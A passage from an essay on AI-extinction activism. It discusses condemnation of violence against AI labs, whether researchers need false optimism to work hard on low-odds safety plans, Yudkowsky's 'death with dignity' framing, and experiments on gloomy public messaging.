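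Duffy also quotes the sociologist Doug McAdam, who says that movements often produce a radical fringe and that its outbursts can make the moderates look more credible. If he is right, campaigners can't rely on the claim that violence always damages their cause. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* doesn't rely on that claim alone. It describes the attacks as contrary to the group's aims "but more to the point, they are morally wrong".

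The violence continued after April. In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* that protesters had vandalised an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centres.

Some critics blame anti-tech violence on people who warn about extinction. In The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt says that such talk radicalises vulnerable people. Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* argues similarly. But the same week in April, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor and left a note against data centres, which suggests opposition to local building rather than a fear of extinction. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that AI's promoters can also make people desperate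 by describing its spread as inevitable.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, responded that some criticism of AI was irresponsible and had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objected to treating all critics as "doomers" who shouldn't voice their concerns, though he softened his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full.

A few of AI's online supporters argued that anyone who really believed in doom would turn to violence, so people who condemned violence must be cowards or liars. Zvi quotes Soares's answer that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones".

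In 2022, Yudkowsky considered whether plain talk about doom might drive someone to a desperate act. He accepted the risk because he thought people were more likely to survive if they could discuss the danger openly. Zvi would also let people state their honest estimates, however grim, but he asks them to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that the companies brought the attacks on themselves. He says PauseAI, among others, should choose its words more carefully. Under his rule, someone who thinks building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone may say so, as a claim about cause and effect.

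## Must people believe in a plan to work hard on it?

People who are honestly told that a plan has a 2% chance of success may stop working on it. This gives Yudkowsky's questioner a better reason for acting as if he *believes* in his scheme than any he offers. If believing made him work harder, the scheme would be more likely to succeed, and his belief would be slightly less false.

### James's climber

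The classic example comes from the American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897). A climber in the Alps can escape danger only by a terrible leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. He will probably jump well if he feels confident, but if he waits for evidence, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James concludes that the climber should believe what he wants to be true, since the belief helps to make it true.

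William James argues that confidence can help make a belief true, as when it helps a climber make a dangerous leap, but he limits this to facts that depend partly on the believer. Nobody's faith affects the movements of the stars, and he thinks wishes should have no influence on beliefs about them. The difficulty of making superhuman AI safe is more like the movements of the stars than the climber's leap. A researcher's confidence can affect how long and how well she works, but it can't make an unsolvable problem solvable.

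The climber also has no other way off the mountain, and he needs his confidence for only a few seconds. A researcher might have to stay confident for ten years, during which someone could find a better plan. James himself wanted people to have "courage weighted with responsibility", like commanders who consider everything that could go wrong and prepare for defeat. He defended a person's right to have faith at their own risk, but that defense doesn't cover a plan that puts everyone else at risk too.

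### Soares's false deadline

Soares once tried to cultivate useful false beliefs. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), he wrote that, on reflection, he considered dangerous AI one possibility among many and expected it to take decades. But he had trained his intuitions to feel that humanity had only 15 years, because he worked much harder when he felt this.

Soares wanted the false deadline because it helped him specialise. Suppose the world should put 30% of its effort into one problem and divide the rest among nine others. It is more efficient for 30% of researchers to work on the first problem full time than for every researcher to spend 30% of their time on it. But each specialist then has to put all their effort into a problem that feels like less than a third of what matters. The deadline made Soares's problem feel worth all of his.

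He kept other false beliefs in what he called compartments. While studying, he treated it as certain that his willpower couldn't run out, although he knew that it could. He advised people to keep checking such beliefs against their real ones so that the false beliefs didn't spread beyond their compartments. One commenter suggested holding them only while wearing a silly hat. He didn't confine the deadline to a compartment, and it affected him all the time. He warned that this technique could cause guilt and intense stress, and he didn't recommend it.

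Soares's false belief about AI was gloomier than his real one, so his extra effort came from urgency rather than hope. This is a problem for the view that people need optimism to work hard. He later added a note to his essay disclaiming it and saying that people can get all the same benefits without compromising their beliefs.

### When a useful false belief pays

Suppose that believing in a plan raises its chance of success from 2% to 3%, but stops the planner from noticing evidence for a better one. Let *e* be the chance that such evidence turns up, and *b* the better plan's chance of success. With the belief, she has a 3% chance. Without it, she switches plans if the evidence appears, so her chance is:

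(1 − *e*) × 2% + *e* × *b*

The belief is therefore worth holding only if *e* × (*b* − 2%) is less than 1%. If the better plan would have a 6% chance of success, the evidence for it must be less than 25% likely to appear. If the better plan would have a 12% chance, the limit is 10%.

A belief she can partly set aside does better. If it hides the evidence only half the time, the limit for the 6% plan rises from 25% to 40%.

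For James's climber, *e* is zero, so confidence has no downside. But *e* is unlikely to be near zero over ten years of research in a field that changes as fast as AI. If MIRI's staff had trained themselves to believe in their research programme, they might have missed their opportunity in politics.

The planner also has to estimate *e* and *b* before she adopts the belief, when she knows least about the alternatives. Once she has adopted it, she is likely to underestimate both.

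The model leaves out how the belief affects her other beliefs. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*, a short commentary on Yudkowsky's post, points out that people infer some beliefs from others, so someone who forces herself to believe she can make survival likely will start making poor predictions about AI in general.

### Getting the effort without the belief

The planner needs only the extra effort, and philosophers have described ways to get it without the belief. In 1992, Michael Bratman distinguished believing a claim from *accepting* it, which means taking it for granted when making a particular decision. Someone planning building work may accept that every contractor will charge the top of his estimated range, because she can't afford to run out of money halfway through. If a friend offers her a bet on the final cost, she will name a lower figure. Her beliefs about the cost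 are the same in both cases, but when she bets she doesn't take the top estimates for granted.

A researcher can similarly accept, in her day-to-day research, that her method can be made to work. She can't design the next experiment well if she keeps reconsidering whether to run it. When she writes to a donor or decides whether to renew the project, she goes back to her 2% estimate. This resembles choosing as if the plan will work, one of the three meanings of "act as if", but she does it only after comparing the plan with its alternatives at their real probabilities, which the scheme-holder never does.

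Philip Pettit proposed in 2004 that hope is the mirror image of precaution. A cautious person acts as if something bad will happen, even if she doesn't think it likely, while a hopeful person acts as if something good will happen, or at least has a good chance. Pettit thinks hope is useful because a person's confidence may rise and fall with every piece of news, and she could lose heart if she let it guide her.

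Steadiness of this kind can greatly improve a project's chance of success. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks and has a 2% chance of success if the researcher finishes it. Each week there is a 3% chance that some disappointment makes it look hopeless when it isn't, and she quits. She then has only about a 5% chance of finishing, so the project has less than a 0.1% chance of success. If she considers quitting only at four scheduled reviews, with the same 3% chance of a false alarm at each, she has an 89% chance of finishing, and the project has about a 1.8% chance of success. She might respond up to 25 weeks late to news that really is bad, but she doesn't have to believe anything false.

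Some setbacks are real evidence that a project is failing. In a 2019 paper on grit, Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul say that people often give up because they lose confidence rather than willpower, and that gritty people stay confident through such setbacks. They argue that this can be rational because reasonable people may differ over how much evidence they need before they change a forecast. They accept that much grit isn't rational, and that whether it is depends partly on the circumstances a person normally faces.

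A single failure is weak evidence in a field where nearly everything fails. Suppose 90% of experiments fail in projects that will never succeed, and 80% fail in projects that eventually will. One failure lowers a 2% forecast of success only to about 1.8%, but ten in a row lower it to about 0.6%. A researcher can reasonably give little weight to any one failure, but she should still track how many there have been.

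Grit in this sense helps a person keep confidence she once had good reason for. Someone who thought from the start that her plan had a 2% chance of success never had that confidence, so she needs some other source of motivation.

### The argument about dignity

In a 2022 post, Yudkowsky advises people to invest emotionally in improving humanity's log odds of survival, which they can actually do, rather than in survival itself.

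The same commentary, *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, compares adopting a new goal with two other ways to avoid giving up. People could change their psychology so that bad odds don't discourage them, which would be ideal but is very hard, or they could change their beliefs to be more hopeful. A new goal can also lead people to choose the wrong act, but according to the commentary, Yudkowsky thinks it does so less than a false belief does.

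An example with invented numbers shows how the new goal could mislead someone. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of survival. A safe project would double the odds, which earns one bit of dignity. A risky project has a one-in-four chance of multiplying the odds by eight, which earns three bits, and otherwise does nothing. The risky project earns only 0.75 bits on average, so someone trying to maximize expected bits would choose the safe one. But the safe project raises the overall chance of survival to 1.98%, and the risky one to about 2.6%. She can avoid this mistake by calculating the overall chance of survival under each project before converting it into bits.

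The most upvoted reply to the post came from a commenter called AI_WAIFU, who said that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity "die with dignity" felt the same as giving up. AI_WAIFU expected to fight much harder for a wonderful future than for dignity. Ladish also finds the phrase demotivating and depressing, though he recognises that others may react differently.

Another critic imagined a man whose mother is starving inside a locked vault. The man is no burglar and probably can't open it in time. The critic thought the man should still look for a way to open the door, rather than for a dignified attempt, and that this would also lead him to better attempts. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in an earlier essay, where he warned that people who only want to *try* are too easily satisfied with the first plan they think of.

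A commenter replied to AI_WAIFU with the story of a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. He grows more pessimistic over the years but can't bear to give up, so all his plans have to assume that time travel is possible. He has plenty of motivation, but it keeps him working on the wrong thing, when he might invent a flying car if he lowered his ambitions.

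Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was warning people against losing touch with reality, and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation. He advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever works. Readers did react very differently to the post. One decided to try to solve alignment because of it, while another cried. But an attitude can make someone feel better without making her more productive, so anyone who follows Bensinger's advice should check how much work she gets done.

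Some people report working hard with neither hope nor a new goal. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described feeling at peace while expecting doom and working against it, and thought meditation had helped. He compared this to survival video games, which people play hard although they know they will eventually lose. He admitted that players can see their progress in such games, while people working on AI risk often can't. A commenter on his essay said he was motivated by fury at people who put his children in danger.

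### How Yudkowsky copes

Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), describes how he stays sane, though he doubts his methods will help anyone else. As a novelist, he considers going mad at the end of the world a cliché. He also tries not to make the end of the world a story about his own feelings. His third method is to decide to stay sane, which he does by not expecting himself to fall apart under stress.

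He insists that this isn't a useful false belief, although it sounds like one. He compares it to a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up, and a few seconds later he does. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to persuade himself that he is more likely to get up than past mornings suggest. He strongly objects to people who tell themselves something is true in the hope that believing it will make it so.

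James's climber could use the same distinction. He could picture the leap in detail and commit himself to it while still thinking he has only a 50% chance of landing safely. It is a psychological question whether this would steady his legs as well as real confidence would, and the answer may differ between climbers.

A commenter doubted that avoiding melodrama is enough, because people may not know what a sane response to the end of the world would be. For example, someone who finds meaning in the hope of leaving something behind may not know what to do if nobody will be there to receive it. The reply was that staying still and dying quietly is a better plan than going crazy, and that people can replace it once they think of a better one. That plan keeps people from doing anything stupid, but it gives them no reason to work.

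### Fighting without hope of success

A fight might be worth having even if it can't be won, an idea the philosopher Daniel Statman examined in a 2008 article about self-defence. Many philosophers think that people may harm an attacker only if this has a reasonable chance of protecting them. The Jews who rose against the Nazis in the Warsaw Ghetto in 1943 had almost no chance of saving their lives, yet hardly anyone thinks they were wrong to fight. Statman argues that they were justified because they were also defending their honour. The Nazis treated them as worthless, and they could reject that treatment by resisting.

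A brave gesture that does nothing for humanity's chance of survival earns no points for dignity in Yudkowsky's sense, but on Statman's view it may still be worth making for the sake of this kind of honour.

If resistance has value of its own, the calculation should include it. Let *p* be the amount by which an act raises the chance of survival, *V* the value of survival, *h* the value of resisting and *c* the value of what is given up to do it. The act is worth doing if *pV* + *h* is greater than *c*. Since *h* doesn't depend on success, it counts even in worlds where survival is impossible and the act would otherwise bring only losses.

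This could justify carrying on when *p* is zero, but it rarely helps anyone choose a plan. If two plans are equally good as acts of resistance, *h* is the same for both and doesn't affect the choice. The planner may also overrate *h* for the plan that looks more heroic, when a dull plan might have a better chance of succeeding.

Statman's argument is also hard to transfer to AI. He writes about victims resisting their attackers. Most AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, and many say they are trying to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument doesn't justify harming them. A campaigner may still reasonably feel that she would be ashamed to have done nothing, and she can act on that feeling through lawful work. If it is her main reason for the work, she should say so, because donors may think they are paying for a better chance of survival.

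### Do gloomy messages make people do less?

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from people describing their own minds. Experiments on public messages also provide evidence, but they test something rather different.

In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and many colleagues published a study of climate messages with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. They compared eleven short interventions with a control group. One intervention was a gloomy account of the effects of climate change, written to provoke negative emotions. In another, participants wrote a letter to someone in a future generation. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share information on social media. They also offered participants a tedious task that would get real trees planted.

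The gloomy account increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. Other interventions had the largest effects on belief (2.3%) and policy support (2.6%). None of the eleven got people to plant more trees, and several reduced the number, possibly because the reading and writing in the study had tired some participants.

The other interventions didn't increase tree planting either, so the study gives little evidence that a more cheerful message would have produced more work. But it suggests that campaigners shouldn't judge a frightening message by how widely people share it.

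In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This result is useful to campaigners who fear that talk of extinction will crowd out other concerns, but it is about worry, which is very different from working on AI for years.

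Neither study shows whether a researcher who gives her plan a 2% chance of success will work less hard. The participants were members of the public who saw a message once and answered questions soon afterwards. The messages were mainly about how serious the danger was, whereas the researcher already takes the danger seriously and doubts that her work will help. That doubt may make her stop, even if learning that the danger was greater than she thought might make her work harder.

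Averages across the public can also mislead when a few people do most of the work. Suppose a gloomy essay about AI discourages 100 readers, who each do an hour less of useful work a week, but leads five others to work on the problem for 40 hours a week. The essay discourages twenty times as many people as it recruits, but the total rises by 100 hours a week. If instead it drives away five full-time researchers and persuades 100 readers to do an extra hour each, the total falls by 100 hours a week, although most of the readers it affected are doing more.

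A better experiment would give every participant the same information about the danger and vary only the stated chance that their work will help. Researchers would then have to follow the participants for months and record how much work they did and whether they switched when a better project became available.
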